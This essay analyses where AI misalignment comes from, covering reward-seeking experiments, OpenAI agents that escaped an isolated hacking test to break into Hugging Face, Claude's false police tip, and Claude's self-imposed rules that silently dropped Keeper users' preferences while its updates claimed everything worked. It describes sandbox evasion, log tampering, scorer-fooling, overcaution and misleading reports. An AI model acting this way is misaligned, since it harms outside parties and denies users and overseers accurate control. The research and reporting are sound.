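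This fits Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument about power better than the insecure-code experiment does, because the model acquired access to other computers as a means to an end. But Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or to earn rewards beyond the task it was working on.

It is difficult to tell whether a model cares about the score or about the task, since the two usually call for the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. The first copy's documents claimed that graders reward one way of writing a loop in code and that OpenAI's leaders prefer another. The second copy's documents claimed the reverse. The measure is

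grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the first style) − (how often the second copy does)

If the first copy used that style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero.

The team applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed only at capabilities. The gap tended to grow as training went on, while comparisons that left out the grader stayed near zero. In honesty tests, believing that graders rewarded honesty affected the model's willingness to break a promise far more in the late version than in the early one. None of these versions had received safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But they show that reinforcement learning at a leading company made a model more responsive to graders in particular, without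 misuse or any doctrine about graders.

Højmark and colleagues point out that even a perfect grader might not prevent a model from learning the wrong goal. A model that values honesty in itself and one that is honest because honesty scores well would earn the same rewards, but they could behave differently once nobody was grading.

### Preferences that no developer chose

Some researchers think that models also acquire a whole system of values in training. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then tried to give each outcome a numerical value, or utility, that would account for a model's choices. They treated utilities as slightly random, with an average μ and a variance σ² for each outcome. The probability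 of choosing *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula predicted larger models' choices better than smaller ones'. Larger models also contradicted themselves less. The largest preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1% of the triples tested.

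Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It is very hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI wanted either. More reassuringly, larger models tended to give lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained coercive power. The preferences of different companies' models also became more alike as the models grew, which led Mazeika and colleagues to suspect that the values come largely from overlapping pretraining data.

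The exchange rates sound more extreme than the choices behind them, because a mild bias can produce a large ratio. The researchers fitted a curve for each country, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives saved. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.2 for both countries and *b* is 0.46 higher for Japan. Ten American lives then equal one Japanese life, because 0.2 × ln 10 is 0.46. But if the two variances add up to 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 68% of the time.

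Critics also doubt that the preferences are stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the main findings did not hold up when a model could say it was indifferent between two outcomes. In separate tests on opinion surveys, they found that reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries' populations. The indifference option is also an imperfect test, because a model could choose it after being trained to sound fair. GPT-4o, for example, may deny preferring one nationality when asked outright.

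Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make the same kind of forced choices either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of different kinds of outcome stayed the same, but the exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. The least stable judgements included those about harm, self-preservation and fairness between groups, the ones that had caused alarm. A change of that size would turn a rate of 10 to 1 into about 4 to 1 or 25 to 1, so the direction of the bias would stay the same but the number would mean little.

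It is also unclear whether these preferences influence what models do. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time when they answered in their own words, but this is still a stated choice. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a more practical test, in which researchers offered outcomes the models had rated highly in return for good work. Direct encouragement could change the quality of the work, but the experiment found no evidence that the stated preferences motivated the models.

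Models evidently pick up biases that nobody chose, and some of these biases are consistent enough to measure. The evidence that they are goals is much weaker than the evidence from CoinRun or from Qi and colleagues' model, where researchers watched a system pursue a goal.

### The charge of carelessness

People wrote every reward in these experiments, so one could argue that the fault is human. A more careful developer would have moved the coin around or closed the loopholes, and "the model learned the wrong goal" may just be an inflated description of sloppy work.

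CoinRun gives this objection considerable support. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the network became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over only the last fifth of each level was enough for a network to find them anywhere. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models did not become more misaligned when they were trained on a version whose tests had no loopholes. Companies also seem able to improve. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

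The objection is therefore right about responsibility. Krueger's point about foreseeable harm applies here, and each published experiment strengthens it by leaving developers less excuse for being surprised.

The developers' carelessness explains why cheating earned a reward, but not why a model rewarded for cheating on programming tests would frame a colleague. In the inoculation experiments, the tests had the same loopholes whether or not the prompt permitted cheating, and the models exploited them in both cases. The developers were equally careless each time, but the results differed because the models learned different things from the same rewards. Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks were also full of loopholes, and their models cheated without acting against anyone.

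Careful training also has limits. Moving the coin works because the researchers already know that its position is the misleading feature. In the maze with the yellow line, they had to test the network to learn that it was following colour. A general assistant's training set contains far more features that occur together, and no finite set can rule out every unwanted goal that fits it. Developers can make the wrong goal less likely by varying the training, but they can't check every situation the model will meet. Qi and colleagues, who work at a company with strong reasons to solve reward hacking, write that the industry "lacks a general solution".

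### The four questions

No one wanted the harm in these experiments or meant to instil the values that appeared, although some of the researchers deliberately created the conditions for the harm. The Anthropic team told its model how to cheat, which makes that study less natural than CoinRun, but in some runs the prompt forbade cheating and the misalignment got worse.

Misuse played no part in these results, because the training had no users. The developers' politics or beliefs about superintelligence would not have mattered either, since a network that only ever sees the coin on the right gets the same scores whatever its developers believe. These cases therefore fit the training explanation more closely than any of the earlier ones, including GPT-4o's flattery, where real people's approval supplied part of the reward.

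Different training would have prevented the harm, but the necessary change varies by case. CoinRun needed different levels, and the cheating models needed a change to either the tests or a sentence in the prompt. Nobody has established what caused the unchosen preferences. Mazeika and colleagues reduced political bias in one model by retraining its choices to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, so a developer may be able to correct such preferences without knowing where they came from. The developer would first have to decide whose preferences to put in their place, and those would then be instilled values.

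## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally gave models a chance to cheat, which researchers did deliberately in the reward-hacking experiments. Agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack it. People have since blamed OpenAI, its models and the way it trained them.

### What happened

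OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, to find out how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI reduced their tendency to refuse hacking requests and left off the filters that block such work in its products.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, without internet access. The agents bypassed the controls that were supposed to isolate them, and some later tampered with the records of their own actions.

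METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to communicate with one another, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

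About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public was already using. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

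Tasks that the agents couldn't solve played a large part. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness. Many agents were thus given a task with no honest solution, which neither OpenAI nor the test's creators had intended.

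### What the agents were looking for

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and said they had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. METR and Redwood found a different motive, which Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked for every task, but some had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they got the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer.

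METR used AI to analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons, including these:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever they might find | 44 |
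| To carry out an assignment from another agent, or a share of the work | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of them, and solutions were the main reason for roughly 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully and acknowledge that the two motives are hard to separate.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents expected. It checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the one they already had. They spent days attacking other people's computers because they were wrong about how OpenAI would grade them.

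Many of the agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but carried on because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. Among agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

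The agents also influenced one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first then continued as if someone with authority had given permission. Because the 700 agents' decisions to attack were not all independent, their number is better evidence of how quickly the behaviour spread than of how often an agent working alone would have attacked.

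METR's findings have other limits. Its staff members Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, spent only six days at OpenAI. They agreed on the scope of the investigation with the company, which could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They received transcripts from the vast majority of the agents on the board but could not run the research model themselves.

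The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically. In one case, the AI's summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators could have missed similar cases.

### How training rewarded these habits

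METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on that comes from OpenAI. The company identified four contributing patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. It searched its models' reasoning and actions in past training runs for the origins of these patterns.

OpenAI's technical report gives two examples of how training rewarded such conduct. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. In the other, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took more control of its computer than OpenAI had intended, changed the time and was rewarded too. This kind of probing became more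 common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

Reinforcement learning on tasks with no honest solution can teach agents to cheat, even if cheating rarely succeeds. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts at such a task, and 10 succeed by cheating. Only those 10 attempts earn a reward, so training makes cheating more likely. An agent that stops and reports a fault earns nothing unless the developer rewards it for stopping.

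OpenAI tries to fix faulty tasks but says the scale of its training makes it difficult to catch them all. It is expanding its use of scores that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Communication between agents had a more innocent origin. OpenAI trains models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that some generalised from this to exchanging notes without it. In the training run it studied, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Agents had started using an improvised message board during training in May, so such a board, and internet access that OpenAI hadn't planned, were available when the research model was trained.

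OpenAI deliberately trained the research model to keep working on hard problems and to collaborate. In the July test, agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the message board. In *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, the blogger ndurner points out that professional programmers rely on the same persistence when they leave a coding agent to work alone for hours. Developers therefore can't solve the problem just by training models to give up easily.

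OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits the laboratory evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can affect what it does elsewhere. But it mostly describes habits that increased during training and then appeared in the attack. OpenAI hasn't reported training a second copy of the model without those rewards, and it says only that they "may have contributed". It also tuned its search to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so it was less likely to notice other causes.

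### The models or the company

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at the University of Cambridge, says the models never strayed from their assigned goal. Experts quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* agree that the models were pursuing a goal humans had given them, in ways nobody anticipated. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American that the models' behavior was not "really running amok".

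There is good evidence for this view. Most of what the agents did was an attempt to pass the test, and they made little effort to deceive people, as opposed to automatic checks. But whether they kept to their assigned goal depends on how one describes that goal. OpenAI told them to use one particular weakness and warned that they would fail if they used another route. An agent that tries to make a cheat look legitimate is still pursuing a passing score, but it has abandoned the task it was given. Like the network in CoinRun, it is following one of two goals that usually go together.

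Several agents moved even further from their instructions, risking failure at their own tasks to collect information that could only help other agents. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." OpenAI had not asked any of them to put a group's interests ahead of their own assignment.

Other commentators blame OpenAI, which set the goal, removed the guardrails and left a path open. The security company Bitdefender argues that OpenAI should answer for failing to isolate its test properly. Recorded Future states its view in the title *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*.

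Much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own account. One of its teams noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused its cybersecurity tests, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage didn't realise how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on.

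OpenAI also left out protections it already had. It estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a test designed after the attack, using the system prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's products could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

These failures explain how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face much better than why they did it. Being willing to help with hacking is different from deciding to hack a company outside the exercise. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't built the research model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour, and it was not a "helpful-only" model, one trained to comply with any request. The few agents that refused to join had the same opportunity and reduced safeguards as the rest, so neither fully explains the attack.

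The hundredfold reduction is important, but it may make the problem sound easier than it is. If, for example, 5% of 20,000 agents would attack infrastructure without the extra protections, a hundredfold reduction would lower the number of attackers from 1,000 to 10, and any of those 10 could share its discovery with the others. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a related concern that OpenAI treats measures that suppress the symptoms of misalignment as if they reduced the misalignment itself.

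### Rogue civilisation or warning

Some people described the agents as a rogue civilisation because of the size of the message board. The computer scientist Cal Newport objects to that language. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, he writes that the model came up with a "quirky (but rational)" plan for reaching the goal it had been given. He cites a finding from ExploitGym that models often broke into a program through a weakness other than the assigned one. He takes this as a sign that language models are unpredictable rather than rebellious.

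Newport wrote in July, before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports, which partly support him. The agents interfered with one another's work, ignored requests to pause and devoted much of their effort to a check that OpenAI had never installed, which doesn't look like the behaviour of a coherent civilisation with its own plans. But they also divided up the work, and one issued hundreds of assignments. Newport's explanation that the model was trying to get stored answers also fits less well with METR's finding about the scorer.

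Cotra, one of the METR investigators, sees the incident as a major warning. OpenAI also calls it a "warning shot", because it shows that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions "that no human directed". This holds even if the agents weren't malicious and had no long-term plans, since Hugging Face would have had to deal with the same intrusion whatever the reason for it.

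How worrying the incident is for the future depends partly on whether the agents would have accepted correction. Ndurner argues that the models remained corrigible (open to correction by people), but adds that the same habit of gaming tests could hide a less corrigible successor. The incident provides little evidence of how the agents would have responded to correction, because no one told them to stop while the attack was at its height. A large share of them stopped at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

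### Anthropic's unintended actions

Other companies have since reported similar behaviour. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found a fourth case in August, in records that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. The incident dated from January, six months before the attack on Hugging Face. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes that Meta made a similar admission.

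On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a wider range of behavior. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed limits on the data or pages it could access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal effects on the outside world.

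The sensitive form was a tip line for unsolved murders in Philadelphia. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July the model opened a page about an unsolved homicide and told the police that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

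Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. The company has since cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized how long Anthropic took to report the tip.

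In both the Philadelphia case and the attack on Hugging Face, a company gave a model an artificial task, left it a route to the real world and noticed the result late. But Claude may simply have treated a real form as part of an exercise. Anthropic's account doesn't show that it was stuck on an impossible problem or trying to fool a scorer. Unintended actions are therefore not limited to OpenAI's models, though their causes may differ.

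### The four questions

No person wanted the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff asked for hacking, but only against test software they had set up. The agents chose the victim themselves, unlike in the 2025 espionage campaign, where people chose the victims. The nearest thing to a hostile user was another agent that posted instructions on the message board.

OpenAI meant to make the research model persistent and collaborative, and the attack depended on both qualities. The case partly resembles that of Gemini's historical images, where a model applied one of Google's chosen values in situations where Google didn't want it. But OpenAI's training apparently also rewarded cheating, which the company never wanted in any situation. OpenAI also didn't mean to teach its models to treat other companies' systems as acceptable targets.

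The attack involved no malicious users, since the only users were OpenAI's testers, and it required no political doctrine. Companies have a reason to train agents to be persistent, because customers pay for agents that finish the job, but a public laboratory working on hard scientific problems would also value persistence.

OpenAI could have prevented the harm by stopping the test after the June alert, using its existing monitoring, isolating the agents better, removing the tasks that no model had solved, or training the model to stop when a task was impossible. So many missed opportunities make a strong case for holding OpenAI responsible. The attack was still not misuse, because no one at the company directed it, and better isolation would have left the model's habits unchanged.

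### What a full root-cause study would have to show

The best explanation on present evidence is that training left the model with bad habits and OpenAI then tested it in conditions that brought them out. To confirm this, researchers would have to vary the training and the test conditions separately. They could take a copy of the research model saved before it learned to cheat, continue training it with and without rewards for cheating, and test both versions with and without the normal safeguards.

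The results might look like this, with made-up rates of attacks on outside systems:

| | Normal safeguards | Reduced safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating earned no reward in training | 0% | 1% |
| Cheating earned rewards in training | 0.1% | 10% |

With these numbers, most attacks would require both bad training and reduced safeguards. Splitting the blame between them by percentage would then make no sense, since removing either would prevent at least nine attacks in ten. If the rate were instead 10% in both rows of the right-hand column, the rewards for cheating would not be the cause, and researchers would have to look for another cause in the training.

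A full study would need similar comparisons for persistence, collaboration training and impossible tasks. Each trial would have to use a whole group of agents with its own message board, because agents that read one another's messages don't provide independent results. The study should also include tasks unrelated to hacking, to find out whether the model had learned to cheat in general or only in tests like ExploitGym. It would also have to test whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances, which METR left open.

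Outside investigators would need access to the training records and the research model. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model, so investigators could not begin without the company's help.

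## Claude overriding its users' instructions

In November 2026, several customers accused Claude of quietly working against them. OpenAI's agents had broken rules to pass a test, but Claude seemed to be following stricter rules than its users had given it. Critics blamed Anthropic's ideology, while the company blamed a habit Claude falls into during long tasks. Training models to resist misuse may also be a cause, because it may make them distrust honest users.

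### Keeper's matchmaking code

The most detailed complaint came from Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper. He said Claude had rewritten Keeper's code to ignore members' preferences about a partner's skin tone. Faisal (2026) reports in *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* that Kozloski discovered this when he had a rival model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, audit the code.

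Kozloski published a timeline based on Claude's logs, Slack messages and the history of changes to the code. The timeline includes several sub-agents, AI agents that each handle part of a larger job.

| Date | Events according to Kozloski |
|---|---|
| 15 October | An engineer told Claude to benchmark every stated preference about looks, including skin tone |
| 20 October | Claude agreed to a request from the head of machine learning to add both members' ethnicities to the attraction model and to drop a feature only if it made the model less accurate |
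| An hour later | The sub-agent that handled planning classed ethnicity as protected and blocked its use unless Keeper's leaders approved it |
| About half an hour after that | A sub-agent acting as a critic extended the block to skin tone |
| 22 October | Claude logged that the block would stand unless the head of machine learning objected, then left skin tone out of a shortened Slack update to Keeper's leaders |
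| Later that day | Claude told an engineer that skin-tone preferences should stay, while another sub-agent removed them |
| 19 November | Claude drafted an update confirming that all stated preferences worked, without mentioning the exclusions |

Keeper calculated that the code had discarded the preferences of about 6.5% of the members who had written preferences about looks. Some of those affected also lost preferences unrelated to skin. In a test that Kozloski shared, a member had marked light skin and blue eyes as "very important", and the code dropped the whole entry, including the preference for blue eyes.

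If the timeline is accurate, the most serious problem is that Claude hid the change. The Slack update left out the one detail that Keeper's leaders needed in order to object. A human programmer might also object to sorting people by skin tone, but saying so would give Keeper a chance to argue, overrule the objection or hire someone else.

Kozloski chose the excerpts himself and has a commercial interest in the dispute. He has offered to show the records to independent researchers. He also accuses Claude of sabotaging a model that estimates members' IQs, but was still gathering evidence for that claim when Faisal wrote.

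Some people sided with Claude. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) quotes an X user who mocked Kozloski for complaining that he could not build "a race and iq based dating app". On this view, Claude was resisting a form of misuse. But even someone who thinks Claude should not have helped can object that it pretended to help.

### The homeowner's security system

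In his speech of 1 December, Vance gave the example of Claude rewriting a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. This example resembles Kozloski's complaint.

Vance's account is much less detailed, though. In the remarks quoted by webindia123, he gave no name, date or source, and didn't say what the homeowner had asked for or whether Claude had disclosed the change. Claude might have removed the feature secretly, proposed removing it and received permission, or left it out of a new version because nobody had mentioned it. Only the secret removal would resemble what Kozloski describes, and even that would not show that Anthropic wanted it.

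### Anthropic's explanation

Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He wrote that some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes "overly attached to rules it makes for itself" during long tasks. He said Anthropic was working to reduce this in future models.

Overcaution fits the way the restriction grew at Keeper. An agent on a long job writes plans and notes. When it or its sub-agents later read these alongside the user's instructions, they can mistake a tentative note for a settled decision. At Keeper, one sub-agent's label became a default, another sub-agent widened it, and Claude then treated the result as the policy unless someone objected. Something similar happened in the attack on Hugging Face, where an agent took another agent's "GO" as permission.

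But overcaution explains why Claude kept the rule better than why it made it. Claude's rule was about ethnicity and skin tone, which people widely associate with discrimination, rather than something like hair colour. It may have learned that association from pretraining text, from Anthropic's efforts to give it good values, or from both. Kozloski favours the explanation based on values and accuses Anthropic of "silently imposing your ideology on paying customers' products". If Anthropic did teach Claude to avoid discrimination, the case would resemble Gemini's historical images, in which a model applied one of its developer's values too broadly.

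Overcaution also doesn't explain the misleading updates. Claude may have lost track of its sub-agents' work, or it may have left the exclusions out of the updates to avoid an argument. The logs record what the agents wrote, which is weak evidence of why they wrote it.

Researchers could test the explanation by giving Claude long coding tasks and putting different rules in its notes, some about race and others about neutral topics such as file names. If Claude stuck to all of them equally, a general tendency to stick to rules would be enough to explain its persistence. If it stuck mainly to the rules about race, its values would be part of the explanation too.

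Claude has also overruled people for apparently ethical reasons in a test. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described an Anthropic simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5, working under the name Atlas, had access to the messages of a fictional Anthropic safety team. Anthropic designed the scenario to test how an agent would behave if it believed its employer was hiding a serious safety risk. Claude overruled a character based on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The scenario was contrived, and a hidden danger is very different from a dating preference, but the result weakens the assumption that Claude overrides people only when its own notes confuse it.

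Arbus advised users to ask Claude to review and remove the rules it has made for itself. That could help a customer who suspects a problem, but Keeper's engineers had no reason to ask until the audit, because Claude's updates indicated that everything worked.

### The hidden limits in Fable 5

Many users doubted Anthropic's denial because the company had secretly weakened Claude's answers before. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that limited the model's help with some AI research. Users who triggered them got worse answers from Fable 5 without being warned.

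Anthropic disclosed the safeguards in the model's system card, a document describing a model and its tests. It wrote that they "will not be visible to the user" and listed three possible methods: altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations (the steering technique OpenAI used to study its "toxic persona" feature) or applying a small amount of extra fine-tuning. Readers of the card could therefore learn that hidden limits existed, but not whether a particular bad answer came from one.

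AI researchers were furious, and some accused Anthropic of trying to hold back competitors. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". In the apology, reproduced on Willison's blog, it explained that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to an older model, Opus 4.8, for flagged requests.

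Anthropic's reasoning about attackers was sound, but secrecy also prevents honest users from reporting mistakes. Users can complain about an open refusal, but if they get a poor answer instead, they may blame the question, the model or bad luck. Anthropic would then hear about fewer of its false positives.

In November the engineer Pietro Schirano revived the accusation, claiming that Claude models tried to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". He had built a tool that sent such work to rival models. Arbus replied that Anthropic did not degrade answers about AI research when people used Claude. It had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training to roughly the level of Opus 5.5. These included writing kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips.

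A model can also do disappointing work because it gives up early, which may look to a user much like holding back on purpose. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that another model, Mythos 5.2, quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests.

Faisal mentions an outside test that comes closer to what users suspect. In 189 Claude Code sessions, Claude coded worse when testers told it its work would train another model without human review. This suggests Claude's performance depends partly on what it believes the work is for. But the testers mentioned both AI research and a lack of oversight, and either could have caused the decline.

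Suspicion of Anthropic's motives has spread to its other safety measures. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, notes that critics were asking whether Anthropic's safeguards also protected its competitive interests. They could do both, since a limit on AI research might slow both a dangerous race and Anthropic's rivals. The commercial benefit alone therefore doesn't show that the safety reason is false.

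### The four questions

The Keeper case and the hidden limits may have felt similar to users, but their causes were different.

| | Keeper's code | Hidden limits in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone want the harm? | No one is known to have | Anthropic wanted to give weaker answers to some requests |
| Did the developer mean to instil the value? | Perhaps a general concern about discrimination, but not this rule, according to Anthropic | Yes |
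| Would it have happened with honest users and no doctrine? | Keeper was open about what it wanted; the role of Anthropic's values is unknown | Honest researchers could receive worse answers, but only because Anthropic had decided to limit such help |
| What would have prevented it? | Training Claude to report its own rules and ask before applying them | Visible safeguards |

Fable 5 did what Anthropic wanted at the expense of some legitimate users, so its hidden limits were not misalignment. In Keeper's case, the model apparently acted against the wishes of both the customer and the developer, which makes it the stronger candidate for misalignment. The present evidence is consistent with Claude having learned a value somewhere and also tending to treat its own rules as instructions, but we can't tell from it how much Anthropic's choices contributed to the value.

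### Whether safeguards can cause misalignment

In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (2026), Siméon Campos, who posts on LessWrong as simeon_c, argues that safeguards against misuse can make models misaligned. He had already written on his Substack about the incident, which involved a swarm of AI agents and his cofounder, known as Davidad. In this later post, he says only that Davidad heard the functional equivalent of HAL's refusal to obey an astronaut in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

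Campos writes that it is hard to make a model resist misuse because safeguards have to work against both casual users and skilled people who keep disguising their requests in new ways. He argues that no human resists manipulation as well as current models do, and that anyone who did would have to be paranoid. He thinks training for this level of resistance leaves models with something like trauma about forbidden subjects, so that they behave badly towards honest users whose work comes near those subjects, and may even seek power or try to preserve themselves.

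The operators in the 2025 espionage campaign lied to Claude about their purpose. A security tester could truthfully give the same explanation, word for word. If Claude has no other information, it can't tell the two apart, so training it to resist the lie will also make it refuse some honest people. This part of the argument doesn't depend on comparing models with traumatised people.

A small error rate can affect many people, because honest users greatly outnumber attackers. Suppose 100 out of every million requests are malicious, and a safeguard stops 99% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the rest. For every million requests, it would stop 99 malicious ones and 9,999 honest ones. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would still leave about ten honest requests blocked for every malicious one. Measuring wrongful refusals well therefore requires requests known to be honest, preferably including some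 that resemble attacks. Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's hidden safeguards had "very few" false positives didn't include a rate, and Mythos 5.2's 63% measures how often it quit early, not how often it wrongly refused.

Campos's larger claim, that this distrust turns into active misbehaviour, rests mainly on one incident. He concluded two days later that the safeguards had caused it, but he reports no comparison with a model that lacked them. DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code on politically sensitive subjects. This would offer some indirect support for his claim if training to avoid those subjects was the cause, but CrowdStrike could not establish that.

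He also points out that recent incidents have clustered around cybersecurity. The attack on Hugging Face is a poor example for his argument because it happened with reduced safeguards. Such attacks became much rarer in a later test with more protections. Incidents may also cluster there because companies test hacking so heavily, or because an agent that misbehaves while hacking can do more visible damage.

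### The experiments Campos proposes

Campos recognises that his claim needs testing. He would first measure how often a model acts against its user on prompts ranging from closely related to cybersecurity to unrelated, and he predicts a steep rise near cybersecurity. Outside researchers could run this test, but a rise would not show that safeguards caused it. Models may also have learned to cheat on hacking tasks in training, and bad behaviour learned that way would probably be most common on similar tasks.

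He also wants developers to work out what share of recent critical cyberattacks involved their models. Since Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the market, he suggests either could double its own figure to roughly estimate the total for closed models. If the total is above 50%, he thinks developers should remove the cyber safeguards trained into their models.

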